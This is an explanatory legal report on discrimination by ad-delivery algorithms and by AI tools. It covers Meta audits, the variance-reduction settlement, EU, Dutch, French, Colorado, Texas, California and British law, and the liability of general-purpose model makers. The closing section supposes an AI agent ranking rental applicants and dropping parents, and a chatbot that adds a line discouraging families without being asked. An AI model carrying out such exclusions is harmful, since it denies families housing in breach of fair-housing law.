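The researchers concluded that regulators should judge an ad by the audience it selects, not by the options the advertiser used. Adapting a rule of thumb from employment law, they suggested treating an audience as suspect if one group is more than 1.25 times as likely to be in it as everyone else. To avoid flagging an ad for men's clothes, they would count only people to whom the ad is relevant. That is sensible, but someone has to decide who those people are, and an advertiser accused of discrimination will want to define them narrowly.

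### Lookalikes that ignore sex and age

The 2019 settlement with the civil rights groups addressed the lookalike problem by removing inputs such as age and sex from Special Ad Audience, the version of the tool used for housing, job and credit ads. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) tested whether this helped in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*. They uploaded a list of 10,000 female New York voters, had Facebook build an audience from it with each tool, and showed both audiences the same ad for Google's search engine. Women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through the original lookalike tool and 91.2% of those who saw it through Special Ad Audience. With a list of men, the shares of men were over 99% and over 95%, and the results for age were similar.

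The new tool could reproduce the skew because an algorithm can recognize a group by what its members do, such as which pages they follow.

The researchers also tested what would happen if an employer, in this case Facebook, sought applicants similar to its current staff. They generated over 12 million possible email addresses ending in "@fb.com", and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to accounts. When they sent a job ad to the resulting Special Ad audience, men made up 88% of the people it reached, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48%, compared with 15% in the random audience. A real employer could have done this in good faith, believing that Facebook had designed the tool to keep employers within the law.

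The evidence on race is weaker because Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad. A Special Ad audience built from Black voters contained 62% of a large sample of Black voters in North Carolina and 12% of a similar sample of white voters. But most of the audience was not on any of the researchers' lists, so its overall racial makeup is unknown.

Facebook removed the inputs it had promised to remove, but the skew remained. Sapiezynski and colleagues used this result to criticize a rule that HUD proposed in August 2019, not to accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. The rule would have let a company defend a model by showing that none of its inputs was a close substitute for a protected trait. But inputs that are each only weakly related to a trait can together predict it well.

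### Skewed delivery with neutral targeting

The tests of lookalike tools concern the audience an advertiser selects. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) studied how the delivery algorithm chose who saw each ad within an audience that excluded nobody by race or sex. HUD had just accused Facebook of discriminating through delivery, and Facebook had replied that HUD had no evidence. The researchers spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads. They ran the ads they wanted to compare at the same time, with the same budget and audience, so that competition from other advertisers affected them equally.

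Facebook reports which media market an ad's viewers are in, so the researchers used location to estimate race. They uploaded lists of white voters from one group of North Carolina markets and Black voters from another.

They advertised eleven kinds of jobs, each with five different pictures. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi company jobs. Housing ads showed little skew by sex but a good deal by race. Their audiences ranged from 51% Black for cheap houses for sale to 72% Black for luxury rentals.

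The researchers found that budget was one of two causes of the skewed delivery. When they ran the same ad on different daily budgets, the campaigns with the smallest budgets reached audiences that were over 55% men, while those with the largest reached under 45% men. This fits an earlier hypothesis that advertisers compete harder for women, so a small budget loses more of the auctions to show ads to them.

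The other cause was Facebook's guess about who would like the ad. The researchers took pictures of stereotypical interest to men or to women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square while the image data stayed in the file. Among all American users, the audience was about 60% men for the invisible "male" pictures and about 45% men for the invisible "female" ones, much like the audiences for the visible versions. Users could not have reacted to pictures they could not see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images and choosing the audience on that basis.

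Even if the landlord with forty apartments avoids every suspicious setting, the friendly stock photo she picks may determine who sees her ad, and she will not know it.

Ali and colleagues called these differences skew and left open whether they were illegal. They also warned that restricting targeting could make delivery more important, because an advertiser who must accept a broad audience gives Facebook more control over who sees the ad.

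### Is it the qualifications?

Facebook had a plausible defense for the job ads. Men may have more experience in the lumber industry, and employers may lawfully look for qualified people. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested that defense in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) by advertising pairs of similar jobs at two employers whose workforces differ by sex. If the algorithm delivered ads based only on qualifications, both ads in a pair should reach about the same mix of men and women.

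| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over half of drivers are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all employees are women) | Netflix (35% of technical employees are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women hold 17.9% of such jobs at car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (women hold 62% of such jobs at jewelry stores) |

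The researchers ran each pair in February 2021 on Facebook and on LinkedIn, for three different audiences. They labeled the ads as job ads, so Facebook's 2019 restrictions applied. On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant skew in the direction of the existing workforce. The Domino's ad went to a higher share of men than the Instacart ad, and Netflix's went to a higher share of women than Nvidia's. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons was significant, and only barely, with the skew in the opposite direction from the existing workforce.

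Differences in qualifications can't easily explain the Facebook result, since the two driving jobs require nearly the same ones. The LinkedIn result suggests that such skew is avoidable, but this result is less certain because LinkedIn did not report viewers' sex. The researchers inferred it from viewers' counties, which LinkedIn hid for roughly a third to more than two fifths of the people who saw the ads.

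The researchers also tested whether the advertiser's stated goal caused the skew. In the main test, they had asked Facebook to show the ads to people likely to apply, as most employers would. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps shrank, but at least two of the three comparisons for each job remained significant. An employer can therefore reduce the skew by choosing the broader goal, but cannot eliminate it that way.

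In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) tested ads for colleges, which Meta's corrections do not cover. They paired ads for three for-profit colleges with ads for three public ones. All six colleges admitted about half or more of their applicants and offered online degrees. One pair was Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, and Colorado State University, where 7% are. When the ads had neutral pictures and wording, Meta showed the for-profit college's ad to relatively more Black users, and the difference was significant for two of the three pairs. The difference grew when the researchers used ads like those the colleges run themselves. The Equal Rights Center alleges the same pattern in its lawsuit in Washington, D.C.

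### How Meta's correction works

Under the 2022 settlement, Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) and began using it in 2023. VRS adjusts how Meta distributes an ad within the audience the advertiser selected, without changing that audience, to make the people who see the ad more similar to the people who could have seen it.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe the calculation. Meta starts with the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen at least one ad of any kind in the past 30 days. It adds up all the ads those people saw in that time and works out what share went to each group. That share is the baseline. Once the new ad is running, Meta works out what share of its showings each group has received and compares the two:

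*variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |baseline share − actual share|*

Suppose the landlord's apartment ad has been shown 2,000 times, with these results:

| Group | Baseline share | Share of this ad's showings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
| White | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

The differences add up to 24 points, and the variance is half that, or 12%. Meta would have to move 12% of the showings, or 240 of them, from white users to everyone else to match the baseline exactly. Meta makes a separate calculation for men and women.

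Meta changes who sees the landlord's ad by adjusting her bids. Suppose a user belongs to a group that has seen too little of the ad. Leaving out the score for ad quality, her ad is worth 15 cents in that user's feed, so it loses to a rival ad worth 18 cents. If Meta multiplies her bid by 1.25 for that user, the ad is worth 18.75 cents and wins. Meta can also lower her bids for users in a group that has seen too much of the ad. It does not tell advertisers what multipliers it used.

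The part of the system that adjusts bids does not receive anyone's sex or race. It gets a numerical summary of each user and the latest measurement of the variance, and it learns from past ads which adjustments reduce the variance. To measure the variance, however, Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and zip code. The correction therefore relies on the same kind of substitutes that made it easy to get around the ban on ethnic targeting.

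### The targets and the reviewer

Meta and the Justice Department agreed in January 2023 on how many housing ads had to come within 10% and within 5% of the baseline in each four-month period:

| Variance no higher than | Ads shown at least 300 times | Ads shown at least 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by sex | 90.2% of ads | 91.7% of ads |
| 5% by sex | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| 10% by estimated race | 80.1% | 81.0% |
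| 5% by estimated race | 56.8% | 61.0% |

The landlord's ad, at 12% by race, would count as a miss, but Meta could still meet its target because it may miss on up to 19% of the ads shown at least 1,000 times. The targets do not apply to ads shown fewer than 300 times.

Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviews Meta's compliance, recalculates the variance from figures Meta provides for each housing ad and compares the totals with the targets. It also examined Meta's method of estimating race, which assigns a user to a group only if the estimated probability is at least 50%. Guidehouse concluded that the cutoff might affect the results but was reasonable because it is considered best practice.

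Guidehouse mainly checks Meta's arithmetic. It cannot look inside Meta's systems and runs no test ads, so it has little way to tell whether Meta counted the showings correctly. Meta also adds random noise to the figures to protect users' privacy, without telling Guidehouse how much. Guidehouse gets no information about what the corrections cost advertisers. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, though the Justice Department had to approve the choice.

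### The 2025 evaluation

Imana and colleagues tested the system with real ads, which the reviewer could not do. They ran each ad twice, once labeled as housing, which turns on the correction, and once without the label. None of the ads was for housing, because Meta forbids running a housing ad without the label. The six ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. Each ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, and the researchers made 36 comparisons, half by race and half by sex.

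The correction worked for race, reducing the variance from above 10% in all 18 comparisons to below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. There was less to correct for sex, since the variance was already within 5% for 15 of the 18 uncorrected ads.

These figures are somewhat circular. Outsiders cannot see Meta's baseline, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the results of the corrected ads, which assumes that the correction works on average. The makeup of the audience provides a partial check. The researchers uploaded equal numbers of Black and white voters, but Meta matched more of the white voters to accounts, so the matched audience was about 43% Black. On average, 42% of the corrected ads' showings went to Black users, close to that share.

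Correcting the ads made their audience more balanced, but they reached 9.82% fewer people on average for the same money, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.02%. In four of six closer comparisons using the hair product ad, which Meta tends to show to Black women, the correction reduced the number of people reached in both groups.

The settlement's measure counts showings, not people. If Meta shows an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women have equal shares, and with an evenly balanced baseline the variance is zero. The measure also counts every ad equally, whether Meta showed it a thousand times or a million, so Meta could in principle concentrate its misses among the largest campaigns. Among almost 33,000 political ads for which figures are public, the researchers found that the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all showings. Housing ads may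 be less concentrated, and the researchers had no evidence that Meta had concentrated its misses this way, but the targets do not prevent it.

Their most worrying result concerned ads for jobs and credit, to which Meta had voluntarily extended the system. The audience for the hair product ad was 60–65% Black without any correction and 43–44% Black when the researchers labeled it as a housing ad. When they labeled it as a job or credit ad, the share was 55–60%, so the variance stayed above the 10% maximum that counts as a success for housing. This result rests on one ad and three audiences, and Meta never promised to meet the same targets outside housing. Still, an employer would probably be wrong to assume that the system treats job ads like housing ads.

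Meta also planned to add ads for insurance and other financial products to the system in January 2025, including the kind of ad that Samantha Liapes says she missed. If Meta treats those ads the way it treated job ads in this test, the change may do little for people like her. The system also does not correct for age, one of the two traits in her case.

The Justice Department called this the first court oversight of Meta's ad system, according to Next TV's *Meta's Targeted Ad System Now Under Court Oversight*. The oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. It is unclear whether Meta still corrects housing ads to the agreed targets. If the settlement expired on schedule, Meta can now decide how strictly to correct them, as it already could for job and credit ads. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, but somebody would have to sue and gather the evidence again to enforce it.

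### Three separate measures

Removing an option, blocking its substitutes and correcting the outcome solve different problems. Removing an option is easy and ends the most blatant exclusions, but it can make the remaining exclusions harder to prove. Liapes could point to the settings that insurers had chosen, but a landlord who uploads a list of white tenants leaves no such record.

Blocking substitutes is harder because nobody can list them all. The 2019 settlement's rule for housing options was based on their names, so it would catch BlackNews.com but probably not online games. Special Ad Audience went further by ignoring whole categories of data, and it still turned a list of women into an audience of women. Blocking everything that correlates with race or sex would leave advertisers with almost no way to choose an audience, and it would not stop discrimination in ad delivery, as the lumber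 and taxi ads show.

Of these measures, the audits found that only correcting outcomes substantially reduced racial skew. But it cannot replace the other two, because Meta compares each ad with the audience the advertiser selected. If everyone on the landlord's list is white, the baseline is 100% white, so the variance is zero even though the ad goes only to white users. The system also ignores family status, as did all of these audits, so there is no comparable evidence on whether Facebook steers apartment ads away from families with children.

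As alternatives to Meta's method, Ali and colleagues suggested showing housing and job ads to a random sample of the chosen audience, or moving them out of the feed into a separate listing service that people can search. A listing service would avoid delivery skew because no algorithm would choose who can see the listings, but it would help only people who already know they want an apartment or a job.

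Imana and colleagues tried a simpler method, dividing a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost. They offered it as proof that a correction need not reduce reach so much, not as a finished design. It would be legally riskier than the current system because it openly sorts people by race and sex, while the current system does not give its bidding software anyone's race. Advertisers could run it themselves only if they could target a housing ad at one race or one sex, and the settlements removed that option.

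## What do newer AI and platform laws ask of providers?

Most of the rules that American judges have applied to Facebook and Workday are older than the software. The European Union and several American states have since written statutes specifically for platforms and AI. These statutes list duties for providers, so nobody first has to show that a provider was a publisher, an agent or an accomplice. Depending on the statute, a duty may arise from the provider's intent, its stated purpose for the tool, or the tool's use in a listed field such as hiring.

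### The EU's ban on ads based on sensitive data

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has applied in full since February 2024. Article 26(3) bans platforms from showing people ads based on profiling that uses "special categories" of personal data. EU privacy law defines these as data about racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation, along with genetic data and some biometric data. The ban has no exception for users who consent.

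The duty falls on the platform, so it can't defend itself by arguing, as Facebook did in California, that an advertiser picked the audience. In Europe today, a platform that hid a rental ad from people with an interest in Judaism would break the rule no matter who asked for the exclusion.

However, the list does not include sex, age or family status, so Article 26(3) would not help Samantha Liapes or stop a landlord from hiding listings from parents.

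The rule does cover some substitutes for race, such as the label "very liberal", which is itself data about political opinions. The EU's highest court held in 2022 that information is also sensitive if it indirectly reveals a listed trait, as a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. By that reasoning, an interest in BlackNews.com might count, but an interest in online games probably would not. It is unsettled whether a delivery algorithm "uses" sensitive data if it only learns from clicks and ends up treating religious groups differently.

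### The Dutch and French findings on job ads

Two national equality bodies have applied ordinary equality law to differences by sex in who is shown job ads. Between 2022 and 2023, the campaign group Global Witness ran real job ads on Facebook in several countries, including France and the Netherlands. Men saw 90.9% of the ads for stereotypically male jobs, such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6% of those for jobs such as preschool teacher, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

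Global Witness and a Dutch women's rights foundation, Bureau Clara Wichmann, took these results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. On February 18, 2025, it found that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by sex. Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*, a notice from the law firm that represented the complainants, sets out the reasoning:

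1. Offering job ads on Facebook is a service, so the company that provides it may not discriminate by sex.
2. The test ads were enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination.
3. Meta then had to refute that presumption and failed. It acknowledged that gender can be part of the algorithm's data but did not show that this was harmless.
4. Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract it, and had not shown that it did so.

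The second and third steps would help American plaintiffs a great deal. Under the Dutch approach, plaintiffs would not have to inspect the algorithm, because once the test results look suspicious, the company that holds the data has to explain them.

The French Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, reached a similar result on October 10, 2025, after a complaint by Global Witness and two French women's groups. HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes its finding that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and that this is indirect discrimination. An American lawyer would call treating users differently because of their gender "disparate treatment." The label also matters in Europe, where a company can justify indirect discrimination by showing that it had a legitimate aim and used proportionate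 means, as Meta could still try to do in court.

Neither decision binds Meta, so anyone who wants to force a change would have to persuade a court. The Dutch Institute issues opinions, which Dutch courts take seriously but need not follow, and the French Defender can recommend changes but cannot order them. The Defender recommended that Meta act within three months, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported that the company rejected the finding.

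### The AI Act and "intended purpose"

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those intended for use in listed fields such as hiring, education, credit scoring, and life and health insurance. For hiring, the list expressly mentions placing targeted job ads and filtering applications. It does not mention private landlords choosing tenants, so the landlord's screening software would be high-risk only if it did something else on the list, such as scoring her applicants' creditworthiness.

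The EU AI Act calls the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name the "provider", and a business that uses the system the "deployer". Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must manage its risks, check its data for bias, document how it works and put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. The deployer has lighter duties, mainly to follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, and monitor it. National authorities enforce these duties with fines. The Act gives a rejected applicant no claim for damages, so she would still have to rely on equality law.

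Whether a general-purpose system is high-risk depends on its "intended purpose", which means the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Any other use is misuse, even if it was foreseeable. Providers of high-risk systems have to plan for foreseeable misuse, but such misuse does not by itself make a system high-risk.

This definition invites a company to write "not for hiring" in its terms and carry on as before. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) try to prevent that. Suppose a company sells a general AI assistant:

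- If its materials present the assistant as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, and the assistant is high-risk.
- If the terms forbid hiring but the website shows a recruiter using the assistant to pick candidates, the ban does not count. The European Commission calls "merely asserting" an exclusion insufficient when the rest of the presentation promotes the use.
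- If the terms, examples and sales material all clearly exclude hiring, the assistant is not high-risk on that account.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, and the final version was due by the end of the year, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*.

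### When the user becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the Act (reproduced as amended on the European Commission's *Article 25* page), a business that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes the system's provider. A recruitment agency that set up the general assistant to rank applicants would take on all the provider's duties, and the company that made the assistant would no longer count as the provider of that system.

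The agency can't easily perform those duties, because it did not build the assistant and may not know how it weighs a résumé. Article 25 therefore requires the original company to cooperate. Amendments in 2026 specified that this includes providing technical documentation, warnings about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But the original company owes none of this if it "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A separate paragraph requires makers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers, though a company that has forbidden that use has little reason to sign one.

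The exception is defensible, since a company should not have to help customers do what it told them not to do. But it can leave the legal duties with the party least able to carry them out. The agency would do better to buy a product meant for hiring, and perhaps the rule is meant to encourage that, but a small firm that starts pasting résumés into a chatbot is unlikely to know what Article 25 requires.

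It is also unclear what counts as modifying an intended purpose. The Act defines the purpose by what the provider says about the system, and a recruiter who types a question doesn't change what the provider has said. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research center CERRE, notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems is harder to discern. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

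None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were to start on August 2, 2026, for the listed fields. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that came into force a week before that date, moved the start to December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. For AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, the date is now August 2, 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause.

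### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first broad American statute on AI discrimination in 2024, but it never took effect. The law would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The legislature postponed its effective date from February to June 2026. In April, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, arguing among other things that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, CFO Dive reported. On April 27 a federal court temporarily barred enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14.

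DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination. The law relies mostly on disclosure and applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) cautioned that xAI's lawsuit could delay that date, but the date had not changed as of late November, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026).

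Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. If the landlord buys a program marketed for screening tenants, its provider must tell her what it is for, which uses are known to be harmful, what kinds of data it was trained on, and how to monitor it. She must tell applicants that she uses it. If she rejects someone, she has 30 days to explain the program's role, and the applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

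The law excludes advertising, search and content moderation. None of the conduct alleged against Facebook would fall under it, whereas the EU treats a system for targeting job ads as high-risk.

The law also exempts a chatbot that gives people information or recommendations if no one has marketed, configured or intended it for one of the listed decisions, and if an acceptable use policy prohibits that use. The text does not require the company to enforce the policy. But the first condition covers the intent of "a person", not just the company's, so a landlord who sets up a chatbot to rank applicants may lose the exemption for her own use.

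When an applicant sues under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, the court divides the fault between provider and user. The provider is liable only to the extent that the landlord used the program in a way the provider intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Contracts that shift one party's liability for its own discriminatory acts to the other are generally void, so vendors and employers in the state will have much less freedom to divide the cost as Chang suggested.

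Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, usually after giving a company 60 days to fix the problem. In August, the attorney general's office proposed that providers list the kinds of decisions their software is not intended for (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, 2026). A company that builds a product on someone else's AI model would also have to pass on the model's documentation. The office revised the draft in October and has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) considers that statement too vague to plan around and asks for at least a year after the final rules before they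 bind anyone.

### Texas and California

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. A disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. A provider has a defense if someone else used its system in a prohibited way.

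For software that ranks tenants by how long they stayed at each address, the Texas intent requirement is about the same as the test in *Feeney*, the veterans' preference case. A harder case is a program that openly lowers the scores of families with children to protect the children from lead paint. Under *Johnson Controls*, that is intentional discrimination whatever the motive. A provider in Texas could argue that "intent to unlawfully discriminate" also requires a purpose to break the law.

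California's rules for employers, in force since October 1, 2025, instead depend on what the software does. They apply the state's employment discrimination statute to any "automated-decision system", a computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. Examples include screening résumés and directing job ads to targeted groups. The rules' definition of an agent covers anyone who performs the employer's traditional functions for it "directly or indirectly", and those functions include recruitment. This definition gives a plaintiff a better argument against an ad platform than federal law does, though she would still have to show that the platform acted for the employer. It also bears on Mobley's California claims against Workday.

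Under the rules, evidence that a company tested for bias, or failed to, is relevant to discrimination claims and defenses. That includes how good and how recent the tests were and what the company did about the results. A company that keeps its tests privileged, as Workday has, will find it hard to use them in its defense.

State laws like these also face federal pressure. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* mentions an executive order by President Trump that challenges state regulation of AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but the federal government can sue over one.

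### Britain's rule on helpers

Great Britain has no comparable AI statute, but its Equality Act 2010 covers helpers in every field it regulates, including jobs, housing and services. Section 112 forbids a person to "knowingly help" someone else discriminate. In 2001 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, interpreted similar words in an older statute and held that any help that is more than negligible is enough, whereas American courts usually require substantial assistance.

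The Act gives the helper a defense if the other person said the conduct was lawful and it was reasonable to believe that. Section 111 separately forbids instructing, causing or inducing someone to discriminate, even if that person does not go through with it. It applies only where the two have a relationship the Act covers, such as business and customer. In America, by contrast, Facebook's advice to "exclude women" could make it liable for aiding only if an advertiser actually discriminated.

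### Triggers and duties compared

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What triggers the provider's duty | Who bears duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 26(3) | In force | Showing an ad based on profiling with sensitive data | The platform |
| Dutch and French equality law | In force, but the findings on Meta are not binding | Providing a service with an unjustified unequal effect | The platform, as provider of the service |
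| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | From December 2, 2027, for the listed fields | An intended purpose in a listed field | Mostly the provider, or a user who changes the purpose |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | From January 1, 2027 | Use in a listed field that the provider intended or marketed | Both, with separate duties |
| Texas AI governance act | In force | Intent to discriminate | Whoever has the intent |
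| California employment rules | In force | Performing an employer's function on its behalf | The employer and its agents |
| British Equality Act, section 112 | In force | Knowledge | Anyone who helps |

### A ban that nobody enforces

Suppose the company that sells the general AI assistant forbids customers from using it to choose among job applicants, and none of its marketing suggests otherwise. Recruiters do so anyway. The company can see this in its logs but never warns anyone or closes an account. The assistant turns out to rank older applicants lower.

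The company would almost certainly not be liable under Texas law, which requires intent to discriminate. Ignoring a forbidden use is not the same as intending discrimination, and the recruiters' misuse is also a defense.

In Colorado the company should also be safe, because it neither intended nor marketed the assistant for hiring. What it knew makes little difference. The law's limit on providers' liability covers any action under the state's anti-discrimination laws, which would seem to include a claim that the company knowingly aided a discriminatory employer. An applicant might argue that such a claim survives because the law preserves any liability "separate and apart" from its own liability section.

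The AI Act leads to a similar result, as long as the company's materials are consistent. If using the assistant this way is enough to modify its purpose, the recruiters would become the providers, and the company would not have to help them comply. The European Commission discusses what companies write and advertise, but does not say whether a company that tolerates a forbidden use has "consistently" excluded it. A regulator could reasonably argue that such a company has not.

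Forbidding users to discriminate does not protect a provider that itself discriminates. Meta's stated policy barred advertisers from targeting job ads by gender, but the Dutch Institute still found against Meta because its own algorithm caused the skew. Likewise, under the Digital Services Act, a platform that uses people's religion to show them ads cannot defend itself by citing terms that forbid advertisers to request this. It would have a better defense if an advertiser secretly chose people by religion and uploaded only their names, because the platform would not have used any sensitive data.

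The outcome in California is harder to predict. The ban suggests that the company never agreed to act on any employer's behalf, but its willingness to keep serving known recruiters suggests otherwise. Even if the company is not an agent, it could be liable for aiding discrimination, but only if it knew that the employers were discriminating, which logs showing that recruiters use the assistant do not prove.

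In Britain the company could argue that it reasonably relied on every customer's promise not to use the assistant this way. It could no longer reasonably rely on that promise once it knew that a particular recruiter was breaking it in order to discriminate. As in California, knowing only about the forbidden use would not be enough.

The laws give companies different incentives to examine how customers use their tools. In Britain and California, what a company learns can count against it if it does nothing. In Colorado, a company that sells a finished product risks little by looking. But a company that makes a component, such as a language model that others build into their products, has a reason not to ask how it is used, because the company is exempt from the provider's duties when someone integrates the component into hiring software without its "actual knowledge".

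## Would these rules reach the maker of a general-purpose AI model?

Nobody appears to have sued the maker of a general-purpose AI model over discrimination that a user carried out with it. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) lists actions against Facebook, a credit union and companies whose software screens rental applicants. A judge hearing the first suit against a model maker would have to reason from cases like those.

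A general-purpose AI model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to answer questions, write on request and, increasingly, carry out tasks in other software. Its maker may run it as a chatbot, sell access to firms that build their own products on it, or publish it for anyone to download. Suppose the landlord with forty apartments still wants no children in her building. She could use such a model in four ways:

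1. The model's maker has added a rental feature to its chatbot, with a ready-made option to exclude parents, and she ticks it.
2. She asks the ordinary chatbot to write an ad that will put families off.
3. She gives a folder of applications to an AI agent, a model that can open files and send emails, and tells it to rank the applicants and drop the parents.
4. She buys a tenant-screening program from another firm, which built it on the model.

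Six things that providers did counted against them in the ad platform cases. The model's maker does all six in the first use and few of them in the last.

| What counted against the provider | Ready-made option | Chatbot writes an ad | Agent drops parents | Another firm's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the category | Yes | No, the landlord does | No, the landlord does | No, the other firm does |
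| Labeling people | Yes, if it works out who is a parent | No | Yes | Perhaps, on the other firm's instructions |
| Requiring or suggesting the criterion | Yes | Only if the model proposes it | Only if the model proposes it | No |
| Promoting the tool for a regulated field | Yes | Only if it courts landlords | Only if it courts landlords | No, the other firm does |
| Carrying out the choice | Yes | In part, since she posts the ad | Yes | In part |
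| Knowing of the misuse | Yes, from the recorded setting | Disputed | Disputed | Rarely |

### The ready-made option

Airbnb already has something close to an "exclude parents" option. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued the company and a host, Jarrod Blake, who had refused to rent an apartment to a mother with three sons aged 9, 11 and 14. Claims Journal (2025) reported that, according to the complaint, Airbnb lets hosts mark a home as unsuitable for infants under 2 or for children aged 2 to 12. Airbnb said that it explicitly forbids discrimination based on familial status.

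The family had first complained to HUD. According to HUD's *Charge of Discrimination*, their complaint accused both the host and the platform of violating the Fair Housing Act's provisions on refusing to rent, unequal terms, and discriminatory advertising. Blake and his company settled in June 2025 and agreed to pay the family $15,000, according to the Justice Department's *United States v Airbnb (N.D. Cal.)* (2025). The claims against Airbnb continued. A ruling against Airbnb that September decided only which court should hear the case, not whether the label is legal.

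In March 2026 the government amended its complaint against Airbnb to describe discriminatory listings in several cities and allege a pattern or practice of discrimination, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Airbnb Inc*. The administration had given up on disparate impact, but expanding this suit is consistent with that because refusing families is disparate treatment.

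An AI company that offered landlords an "exclude parents" option would be at least as exposed to liability as Airbnb. A tenant would have a strong claim that the company itself made a home unavailable because of familial status and, in states that forbid aiding discrimination, a strong claim that it aided the landlord. Section 230 would probably not protect the company, because it wrote the option itself, as Roommates.com wrote its menus.

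The company could still argue that the option has a lawful use, because some buildings for people aged 55 and over may lawfully exclude children. That argument would be much stronger if the company checked that a building qualified. The company could also describe the option as a safety warning, for example about an unfenced pool. Under the reasoning in *Johnson Controls*, a protective motive does not excuse an open exclusion, but a label that warns parents without stopping them from applying is not an exclusion.

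Many AI products also offer suggested prompts that a user can click instead of typing. If a chatbot's rental page suggested "Write a listing aimed at couples without children", the company would have supplied the criterion, as it would with a menu.

### The open prompt

When the landlord types her own request, the company hasn't chosen a category or suggested anything. Its prompt box then looks like the comments box on Roommates.com, for which Section 230 protected the site.

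Roommates.com published its users' comments as written, whereas a chatbot answers the landlord with new sentences. The Ninth Circuit treated the questions that Roommates.com wrote as the company's own content, so by the same reasoning the chatbot's answer is at least partly the AI company's own content.

How large that part is depends on the request:

- The landlord pastes in an ad that ends "no children" and asks the chatbot to fix the spelling. The company is in the position of the editor who corrects a typo, and Section 230 should protect it.
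- She asks for an ad that will put families off, and the model writes that the apartment is "ideal for professional couples, not for little ones". The preference is hers and the wording is the model's.
- She doesn't mention families at all, and the model adds the line itself. Both the preference and the wording are then the model's.
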